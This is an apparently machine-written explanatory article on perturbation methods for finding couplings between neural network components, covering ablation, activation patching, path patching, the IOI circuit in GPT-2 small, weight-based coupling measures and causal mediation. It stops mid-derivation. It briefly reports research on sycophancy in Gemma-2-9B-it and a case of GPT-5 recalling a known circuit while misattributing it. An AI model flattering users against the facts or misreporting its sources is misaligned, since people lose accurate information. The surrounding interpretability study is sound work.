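# Finding hidden couplings between neural network components by perturbation

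## Perturbing a network and reading the response

Perturbation experiments test how the parts of a trained neural network depend on one another. A researcher changes one part, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and records what changes elsewhere. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal components and their computations produce its behaviour. A component is any part that a researcher can alter on its own, from a single neuron to a whole layer. The deliberate change is the perturbation, and the change it causes in another component or in the output is the response. Two components are coupled when the activity or effect of one depends on the state of the other.

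Some couplings become visible only when researchers perturb the network. For example, language models contain components that do little until another component fails, and then make up for part of the loss. Someone who studies only the weights, or only activity recorded in normal operation, can easily miss these couplings.

Most of these experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A large share use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Readers expect the next word to be "Mary", the indirect object.

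### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix supplies a vector for each token (768 numbers in GPT-2 small), and GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the network keeps at each token position. Each layer then makes two additions to it, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP (multilayer perceptron):

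$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The layers affect one another only through this stream, which does no processing itself.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to produce three short vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the query's position. The query and key matrices determine where a head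 takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies and in what form. A head "attends to" a word when the weight on that word is large. "Reading" means multiplying by a matrix, and "writing" means adding to the residual stream.

The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the residual stream.

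Before each of these steps, GPT-2 normalizes the vector by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so a change in one component's output slightly rescales what later components receive from all the others. After the last layer and a final normalization, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions from the individual components, apart from the normalization.

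Newer models differ in the details. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, most of them apply position information inside the attention heads, and many use MLPs with an extra gating matrix. They keep the additive residual stream, on which the experiments rely.

This architecture rules out some couplings. Heads in the same layer take the same residual stream as input and run in parallel, so none of them can affect another within one forward pass. Nothing at a later position can affect an earlier one either.

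### Observing and intervening

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) divide interpretability techniques into observational ones, which read a network's internal state without altering it, and interventional ones, which modify an activation and measure how the output changes. The logit lens, a well-known observational technique, applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to see which tokens the vector is closest to. It can show that information is present at that layer, but not whether later layers use it.

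Recorded activity can also mislead about couplings. The outputs of two heads in one layer may rise and fall together over thousands of sentences because both depend on the same input, even though neither can influence the other. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found a correlation that looked much more like a cause. They ran GPT-2 small on 300 Mary-and-John sentences and compared the activity of its learned features between the sentences it completed correctly and those it did not. These features are directions in the residual stream that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had extracted. One feature was about 56 times more active on the failures. It responded to the word "keys", and the model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which one person gave the other "the keys".

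The two researchers then removed the feature from the residual stream on those 45 sentences. If it had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. The feature also topped the list in only one of five different samples of sentences. The ablation rules out the simplest causal explanation, but the cause may still lie in an earlier layer or in several features acting together.

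Perturbing a network is modelled on experiments in neuroscience, where researchers damage a region of the brain (a lesion) or drive it electrically (stimulation) and look for changes in behaviour. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that neuroscientists often could not understand how a system computes from the activity of individual neurons alone, and they list causal manipulation among the methods that neuroscience shares with research on artificial networks. Artificial networks are easier to study this way because an experimenter can run one twice on exactly the same input, changing a single number inside the network.

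### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, and the choice of value can change the result. The simplest choice is zero, but this can disrupt later components that rely on the ablated component's average output as a constant offset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over ordinary test sentences would have preserved the fact that one of the names occurs twice, which is the information the task requires. A third variant, resample ablation, inserts the component's actual output on some other input.

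Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, in which the experimenter saves a component's activation on one input and inserts it into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the precision of patching with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The activations on this prompt carry the language of the sentence, the identity of the landmark and the fact that the sentence is about a location, and an ablation may disturb any of these. Patching in an activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching in one from the Italian version of the prompt changes the language. However, patching can find only components that handle the difference between the two prompts.

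Experimenters call one input clean and the other corrupted. Patching a corrupted activation into a clean run is called noising, and patching a clean activation into a corrupted run is called denoising.

To measure the response on the Mary-and-John task, they mostly use the logit difference, Logit(Mary) − Logit(John). A component that raises both names equally leaves it unchanged, and a component that writes a fixed amount in favour of "Mary" shifts it by about the same amount whatever the others do. Probabilities lack this property: as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it stood. Over 100,000 test sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which makes the right name roughly 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3%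 of the time. (Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figure of about 80% comes from a stricter test, in which the model had to produce the name outright.)

One of their noising experiments runs as follows.

1. **Clean run.** The model processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Over the test sentences, the logit difference in this run averages 3.55.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". One word has changed, and the right answer is now "John". The experimenter saves the outputs of four attention heads from layers 7 and 8.
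3. **Patched run.** The model processes the clean sentence again. The experimenter overwrites the outputs of the four heads with the saved ones, and all later components recompute on the altered residual stream. The logit difference, still Mary minus John, now averages −3.16.

The model sees John giving the drink and predicts that John will receive it. To compare patches across tasks, researchers often rescale such results. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, uses a common form of the score:

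$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

A value of 1 means clean behaviour and 0 means corrupted behaviour. If the corrupted run scores about −3.55, as the symmetry between the names suggests, the patched run has a value of about 0.05. Four of the 144 heads account for nearly all of the preference.

Tests with other corrupted sentences showed that the four heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. Inverting only the position information lowered the logit difference to −0.99, and inverting only the name information lowered it to 1.77. The two effects are nearly additive, and the formula 2.31*p* + 0.99*t* reproduces the measurements with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. Here *p* is 1 for original position information and −1 for inverted, and *t* is the same for name information, except that it is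 0 for an unrelated name.

### Paths, directions and weights

Ordinary patching changes the input of every later component, so it cannot show whether the four heads act on the output directly or through other heads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, alters only the route from one sender to one receiver. It takes four passes, and the first two record all activations on the original and the new input. The third runs the original input with the sender fixed at its output on the new input and every other attention head fixed at its original output, and records the resulting input to the receiver. The fourth runs the original input normally, except that the recorded value replaces the receiver's input. MLPs and normalizations between the sender and receiver are still recomputed, so "direct" here means "not through another attention head".

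The receiver can be the final residual stream or another head's queries, keys or values, so the method can distinguish a head that changes where a later head attends from one that changes what the later head copies.

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, without replacing anything: $x \to x + \alpha v$, where α sets the strength. The vector is commonly a difference between two averages, as in *Steer2Edit* (2026). For example, *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes a direction for instruction-following by averaging the residual stream over prompts with an instruction and subtracting the average over the same prompts without it. Because α can take any value, an experimenter can also vary the size of the perturbation smoothly.

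The last kind of perturbation changes weights. Unlike an edited activation, which lasts for one run, an edited weight changes how the component treats every input. Sun and colleagues take a base model and a further-trained version of it, copy one component's weights from the second into the first, and run both on the same input. Their score, which has the form given above, is the share of the gap between the two models that the transplanted weights close. They measure the gap by how closely the internal state matches the instruction-following direction. They change weights because activation patching can make a component look decisive when it merely collects signals that earlier components produced.

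### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Researchers call the Mary-and-John task indirect object identification, or IOI. A model can solve it by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. In 2022 Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that together carry out something close to this procedure, and they called the set a circuit. Heads are usually numbered from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

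| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and send a similar signal |
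| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over when an experimenter ablates the name movers |

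They found the groups by working backwards from the output. Path patching from each head directly to the logits identified a handful of heads. Replacing 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and replacing 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. To check that these three heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's value and output matrices and on to the logits. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

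The next round of path patching targeted the name movers' queries and identified the same four S-inhibition heads as the patching run above. Replacing these heads' contribution shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John". A third round, on the S-inhibition heads' values, identified the duplicate-token and induction heads, and a fourth identified the previous-token heads on which the induction heads depend. Three heads in these early groups (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) have more diffuse attention patterns and act through the S-inhibition heads' keys.

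The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all heads outside it. They analysed only the attention heads, not the MLP layers, and left open how the induction heads, which usually predict a repeated word, come to signal a position.

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small remains the main test bed for perturbation methods, although the model has only 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the circuit the most common benchmark for methods that locate components, and re-measure its heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. They say it is widely used because Wang and colleagues found it by hand and by ablating whole groups of heads, which gives later methods an independent description to compare against. Because the circuit is so well known, an AI agent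 that "rediscovers" it may only be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 outlines the circuit and its main groups of heads, and credits the work to Anthropic.

The neat division into groups may also be unusual. In a first look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly influenced the logits, but some of those heads attended to neither name.

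## Connections in the weights versus influence in operation

Researchers know every weight of a trained network, and two components can affect each other only through those weights. A coupling between them can still be hidden because it also depends on the state of the rest of the network, which changes with every input. Comparing the two components' weights or their recorded activity therefore does not reveal it.

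Whether a coupling is hidden therefore depends on the method used to look for it. The weights still determine the coupling, and a researcher can compute it by running the network twice, with and without a change to one of the components.

### Wiring and signalling in a worm

Neuroscientists face a harder version of this problem, because brains do have connections that are missing from the wiring diagram. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well the most mature diagram, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, predicts the effects of neurons on one another. They made the neurons of 113 worms sensitive to light, activated one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded calcium levels, which track activity, across the rest of the head. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

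In 1,310 pairs (6%), the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Pairs with a direct synaptic connection were more likely to respond than other pairs, but many of them passed an equally strict test for showing no response. A simulation built from the wiring diagram predicted response sizes less accurately than a single average value would have (R² below zero). Some of this failure may come from the simulation's assumptions about the sign, strength and timing of each synapse. Fitting the signs and strengths to the measurements improved the match, but it was still poor.

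Signals that bypass the synapses explain some of the other mismatches between wiring and influence. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but it releases peptides that drift to other neurons. When the experimenters activated RID, the neurons URX, ADL and AWB responded strongly, although the shortest wired routes to them take two or three steps through fragile contacts. In mutant worms with defective peptide release, the responses shrank or disappeared. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons in which one responded to the other in worms without the mutation but not in the mutants.

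The wiring and signaling networks also differ in their overall layout. According to *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* (2025), groups of neurons that signal to one another mostly do not match the groups in the wiring, although the pharynx forms its own group in both. Only one left-right pair of neurons, AVE, is a hub in both networks.

Transformers have no peptides that diffuse between neurons, but the rest of the result can still apply to them. A direct connection between two neurons may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one to respond when the other is perturbed. The measured response includes the effects of every path between them and depends on the network's state at the time.

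### The coupling coefficient

To compare weights with influence, one first needs a number for how strongly the weights connect two components. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues proposed one for attention heads in 2021. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extends it to every kind of component under the name "coupling coefficient". (This is a different Wang from the first author of the IOI study.) For a component that writes to the residual stream and a later one that reads from it,

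$$C = \frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|}$$

The writer adds to the stream through the matrix *W*, the reader takes from it through the matrix *R*, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a head, *W* combines its value and output matrices. A head reads from the stream separately for its queries, keys and values, so each pair of heads has three coefficients. For two neurons, *R* and *W* are single vectors, and *C* is the absolute value of their cosine similarity.

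Take a residual stream with only four dimensions. The writer writes along the first axis with strength 3 and along the second with strength 1. The reader reads the first axis with strength 2 and the third with strength 1:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\\0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad RW=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The norms of *W*, *R* and *RW* are √10, √5 and 6, so *C* = 6/√50 ≈ 0.85 and *C*² = 0.72. Swapping the reader's two strengths lowers the norm of *RW* to 3 and *C*² to 0.18. The two components still share exactly one axis, but most of the reader's strength is now on its other axis.

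In general,

$$C^2=\sum_{k,l}p_k\,q_l\cos^2\theta_{kl}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared strength in its *k*-th direction, $q_l$ is the writer's share in its *l*-th direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between the two. In the example, the shared axis has 0.8 of the reader's squared strength and 0.9 of the writer's, and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The squared coordinates of a unit vector in *d* dimensions sum to one, so a randomly oriented vector has an average squared cosine of 1/*d* with any fixed direction. *C*² is a weighted average of squared cosines, so its chance level is E[*C*²] = 1/*d* whatever the strengths. In the example, the chance level is 0.25, so the original reader is well above chance and the altered one is below it. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the chance level is 0.0013, which corresponds to a *C* of about 0.036.

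### The communication map

Wang computed the coefficient for every eligible pair of components in seven models, from GPT-2 small to a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Averaged over queries, keys and values, 70 to 89% of head pairs, depending on the model, lie more than two standard deviations from chance. In GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs are above chance through the keys and 34% are below, while through the values 25% are above and 65% are below. In models with random weights, only 2 to 3% of pairs deviate this far in each direction, so training produces the pattern. In the Pythia models that Wang followed through training, most of the above-chance pairs appeared within the first thousand steps, and most of the below-chance pairs appeared later.

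When nearly every pair deviates from chance, deviation alone cannot identify the important ones. Wang therefore compared each pair with others of the same kind and the same distance in layers, and kept 1,051 of the 28,512 possible head-to-head connections in GPT-2 small. A clustering algorithm divided the connected heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contains the five heads that behave most clearly as induction heads, along with the name movers 9.6 and 9.9.

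Wang then tested whether this community carries out in-context copying. The model received 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat of them. Random tokens are unpredictable the first time, so the fall in the model's prediction error on the repeat measures how well it copies. Mean ablation of different parts of the community gave these results:

| Ablated heads | Number | Copying lost | Median loss for matched random heads |
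|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Other community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The row with 25 heads is the most informative because it excludes the induction heads that could be found from their behaviour. The clustering grouped these 25 heads with the induction heads using only weights, and copying largely fails when the 25 are removed. The result for the 24 heads is weaker because removing one of the five random control sets destroyed 36.1%.

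The test worked in most of the other models too. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, ablating the community destroyed 97.1% of copying, while ablating the same number of heads from outside it destroyed 2.9%. But that community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so it hardly narrows down which heads matter for copying. In GPT-Neo, another small model, ablating random sets of heads did almost as much damage as ablating the community.

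A second application is harder to interpret because, in some models, it damaged much more than copying. Wang pooled the weights of all heads to find the directions they use most, chose the two most closely tied to word position, and deleted them from the residual stream. This removed 82 to 96% of copying in six models. In the three Pythia models, it also raised the prediction error on ordinary text by more than 8 nats, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of about 3,000.

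Wang ablates sets of heads or neurons, but none of these experiments compares an individual pair's coefficient in *C* with the effect that one member of the pair has on the other. Wang writes that the map charts "potential connectivity, not traffic". A direct test would path-patch from each writer to each reader and check whether the effects follow *C*.

In the table, head 4.11 has the largest coefficient of any head into the keys of every induction head, yet ablating it alone reduces copying by 1.9%. The connection may still be in use. Removing 4.11 together with the 24 other heads reduces copying by far more than the sum of the losses from removing 4.11 alone and the 24 alone, which suggests that some of those heads can do the same job as 4.11. The weights of 4.11 and an induction head do not show this redundancy.

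*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) comes closest to a check against known links. Its alternative to *C* measures how much two components' sets of directions overlap and ignores the strengths. In the four-dimensional example, both versions of the reader score 1, for one shared axis.

They ranked all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by each measure and checked how well the top-ranked pairs picked out 36 heads with known roles, mostly from the IOI circuit. Their score is the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one, since 36 of the 144 heads count as correct. The original coefficient averaged 0.265, barely better than random, and the overlap measure averaged 0.395. These scores may understate how well both measures work, because a head outside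 the IOI circuit may have strong connections that serve other tasks.

Individual links gave mixed results. The S-inhibition head 8.10 and the name mover 9.6, whose connection the IOI study had confirmed by path patching, overlap strongly. But the overlap is small between the outputs of the duplicate-token or induction heads and the keys of the S-inhibition heads, although the IOI study had found that this route matters too. The results also depend on the formula. The two measures rank connections similarly over all pairs, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations are between −0.25 and 0.19. Selecting extreme pairs lowers a correlation by itself, but the two measures still pick out different connections as the strongest.

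### How influence escapes a pairwise map

A better formula for overlap would not solve the problem, because several operations in a transformer depend on more than two components at once.

Attention is the most obvious case. The output of a head at position *i* is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, $W_{OV}$ is the fixed product of the output and value matrices, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, which the network recomputes for every input. *C* takes account only of the fixed matrix. If a writer has left its result at a position that receives no attention, the reader gets none of it, however large the coefficient.

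The attention score is a product, $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. When one component writes the relevant part of $x_i$ and another writes the relevant part of $x_j$, the effect of each depends on the output of the other. For example, an S-inhibition head can steer a name mover away from "John" only if the key at that position contains something for the altered query to match. *C* scores the two components separately, so it does not capture this dependence.

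The softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores at the other positions. Suppose a head gives two earlier words a score of 2 each, so each receives an attention weight of 0.5. If some component raises the first score to 4, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. The second word now contributes about a quarter of what it did before, although nothing has changed at its position.

MLP neurons have thresholds. Suppose a neuron's non-linear function returns zero for negative inputs, and the rest of the stream holds its input at −3. Two writers that each add 2 have no effect separately, even if both are perfectly aligned with the neuron, but together they bring the input to 1 and activate it. Recorded activity would not reveal this joint effect if the two writers never acted together on the recorded inputs. GPT-2 uses a smoother function, so the separate effects would be small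 instead of zero. In the gated MLPs of newer models, one reading of the stream multiplies another, so a writer that changes only one of them has no influence on the neuron when the other is zero.

Normalization connects components even when they share no direction. Wang folds the fixed parts of normalization into the reading matrices, but leaves the division by the standard deviation out of the map because it changes with the input. This division rescales all of a reading component's inputs equally, so their ranking stays the same. But if ablating a component lowers the standard deviation by 10%, later components receive everything else about 11% more strongly, even those whose coefficient with the ablated component is zero. This rescaling accounts for part of the self-repair that follows an ablation.

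Finally, one component can influence another through intermediate components, but *C* covers only the direct route. Between a head in the first layer of GPT-2 small and one in the last, there are 120 routes through one other head and 6,480 through two, not counting routes that involve MLPs. Two routes may reinforce or cancel each other, and *C* cannot show which because it is never negative. The changing normalization factor also makes the strength of a route uncertain at every step.

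### Predicting effects without intervening

Static descriptions can still help researchers guess which components matter. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tested how much they help, using learned features of a language model. Researchers usually describe a feature by the passages that activate it most and the output tokens it directly favours. The study looked for features with indistinguishable descriptions and found two for the prompt "What is the color of grass?". Both were active on the prompt and seemed to stand for "green". Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

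The two features differed in effect because they connect to different features in later layers. The one with an effect connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other connects to features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. When the team asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue), so the same weights affected the answer to one question but not the other.

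The team then assembled ten groups of three to five look-alike features, in each of which only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from descriptions alone. A normalized rank of 0 means it always put the causal feature first, 1 means it always put that feature last, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalized rank of the causal feature |
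|---|---|
| Activating passages | 0.457 |
| Activating passages and output tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating passages and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Ranking the features from passages alone was hardly better than guessing. With everything included, the causal feature in a group of four would rank just below second on average. Downstream connections improved the ranking more than output tokens did, but the test used only ten groups, all difficult by design, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. The list of downstream features also reflects more than the weights, because the team weighted each connection by how the two features are active together on real text.

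A unit's recorded activity doesn't show whether the unit raises or lowers an output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, studied ResNet-50, an image classifier. Its units never have negative activity, but a highly active unit can still lower the score of the class that the network predicts. They estimated each unit's positive or negative contribution using gradients, which measure how the output would change if the unit's activity changed slightly. They then grouped the network's channels (sets of units that detect the same pattern across an image) by contribution and, separately, by activity. With the contribution-based groups, they could stop the network from recognizing a chosen class by ablating (removing) fewer channels than with the activity-based groups.

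In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found a more extreme mismatch in a language model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users against the facts. The model responded to 948 situations involving social pressure while playing a warm, an ingratiating, a conflict-averse or a neutral character. For 96 attention heads in six layers, they recorded six measures of activity, such as how widely a head spreads its attention and how large its output is. They also ablated each head and measured the change in the predicted next token.

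Head 30.7 looked ordinary on all six measures, but in the ablations it was the head most specific to sycophancy. Head 26.12's attention shifted more than any other head's when the model played a sycophantic character, yet removing the head barely changed the output. The shift was probably an effect of the sycophantic state rather than a cause of it.

The ranking of head 30.7 depends on a questionable score. Jain and colleagues divide the effect of replacing a head's output with zero by the effect of replacing it with an average. They read a high ratio (13 to 23 for this head) as a sign of information that the average cannot supply, but a high ratio means that the average is a much better substitute than zero, which would also be true if the head's output were nearly constant. Firmer support comes from a simpler comparison, in which setting the head's output to zero disturbed the warm character's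 predictions 2.34 times as much as those of the other two sycophantic characters. The study did not examine the weights, so we don't know whether a coefficient like *C* would have identified the head.

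## What a single perturbation measures

The measured effect of patching a component depends partly on what the rest of the network is processing at the time, though researchers usually treat it as the component's importance. In GPT-2 small, patching name mover head 9.9 in one direction has the largest effect of all 144 heads. Its effect is almost nine times smaller in the other direction, where it ranks twelfth.

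### Total, direct and indirect effects

The terms for such effects come from causal inference. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference between a patient's outcome with the drug and without it. The direct effect is the difference from the outcome without the drug when the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The indirect effect is the difference from that same outcome when the patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Aspirin is the mediator, the variable through which the indirect effect passes.

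Doctors can rarely measure these effects in an individual because they cannot both treat and not treat the same patient, but researchers can run the same neural network with and without a change. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, with neurons and attention heads as mediators. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" was to raise this ratio to 13.1. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they used activation patching, keeping "nurse" in the prompt but setting the neuron to the value it has for "man". To find the direct effect, they changed the word but held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

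Pearl showed that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but they need not in others. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug and aspirin cure the disease together but do nothing separately. The drug's direct and indirect effects are both zero, but its total effect is a cure.

Transformers are not linear, so Vig and colleagues were surprised that the two effects of GPT-2's most influential attention heads roughly added up to the total effect. They noted that this also requires an absence of interaction, which happened to hold approximately in their data.

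### Noising and denoising

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues worked out what activation patching measures when this condition fails. Let *a* be the clean input and *a*′ the corrupted one. *M*(*a*) is the component's activation on the clean input, and *Y* is a measure of the output, such as the logit difference. *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) is then the output when the network runs on the clean input with the component's activation taken from the corrupted one. There are four possible runs:

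| | Clean activation in the component | Corrupted activation in the component |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest of the network on the clean input** | *Y*(*a*) | *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) |
| **Rest of the network on the corrupted input** | *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) | *Y*(*a*′) |

Denoising compares the runs in the bottom row and measures the pure indirect effect (PIE). Noising compares the runs in the top row and measures the natural indirect effect (NIE):

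$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a'), \qquad \text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

Both procedures exchange the same two activations, but the rest of the network is in a different state. The difference between the results is the interaction term, INT:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a'), \qquad \text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

The right-hand column gives the pure direct effect, PDE = *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) − *Y*(*a*′), which is the effect of changing the input while the component keeps its corrupted activation. The total effect is

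$$\text{TE} = Y(a) - Y(a') = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}$$

INT is therefore the total effect minus both the effect of changing only the component and the effect of changing only everything else.

If the corrupted input is the reference, Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the quantity called PIE here. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later naming convention from epidemiology. Their decomposition also requires an actual corrupted input, so PIE and INT are undefined for mean ablation, which inserts an activation that no single input produces.

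### Two toy cases

Suppose that a component and the rest of the network each send a signal to the output. Each signal is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. What patching reveals depends on how the output combines them:

| Output | *Y*(*a*) | *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) | *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) | *Y*(*a*′) | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only if both signals are 1 (AND) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
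| 1 if at least one signal is 1 (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average of the signals | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the output needs both the component's signal and another one (AND), denoising the component has no effect because the other signal is still missing, while noising it destroys the output. When either signal is enough (OR), noising the component has no effect, while denoising it restores the output completely. An experimenter who patches in only one direction will overlook the component in one of these cases. Both directions give the same answer only when the signals add.

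Heimersheim and Nanda had already used AND and OR gates to describe the difference between noising and denoising. They imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron restores it, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects both words. If only the head is denoised, it copies "Nobel" to a position where "Peace" is missing, and the completion stays broken.

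Philosophers discuss a version of the OR case in which two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so a test that removes only Suzy's throw shows no effect on whether the bottle breaks. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compare this case to the name movers and their backups in the IOI circuit.

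### Why every component has a bypass

The interaction is hard to avoid because transformer components add their outputs to the residual stream. A head's output *h* is added to *r*, the sum of the residual stream that entered the layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. Later layers receive only the total, *r* + *h*. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call *r* the bypass, because it carries information about the input past the component. For an MLP layer, the bypass is the residual stream after the attention heads have written to it. In Pythia models, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so a head's bypass also includes the output of the MLP in its layer.

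Patching the head replaces *h* with *h*′ and leaves *r* unchanged. The effect of this replacement can still depend on *r*, because attention, the MLPs and normalization in the later layers are not linear. Patching a smaller component doesn't remove this dependence, since even a single neuron's output is added to the same sum.

In causal inference, a recanting witness is a variable that affects the outcome both through the mediator and by other paths. When such a variable exists, standard experiments cannot in general isolate the effect that passes through the mediator. The residual stream entering a transformer layer is a recanting witness for every component in that layer.

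### Interaction as curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derived a formula for the size of the interaction. Let Ψ(*z*) be the output as a function of the residual stream *z* just after the component has written to it. Let $\delta_M = h - h'$ be the difference in the component's output between the clean and corrupted inputs, and let $\delta_B = r - r'$ be the difference in the bypass. Then

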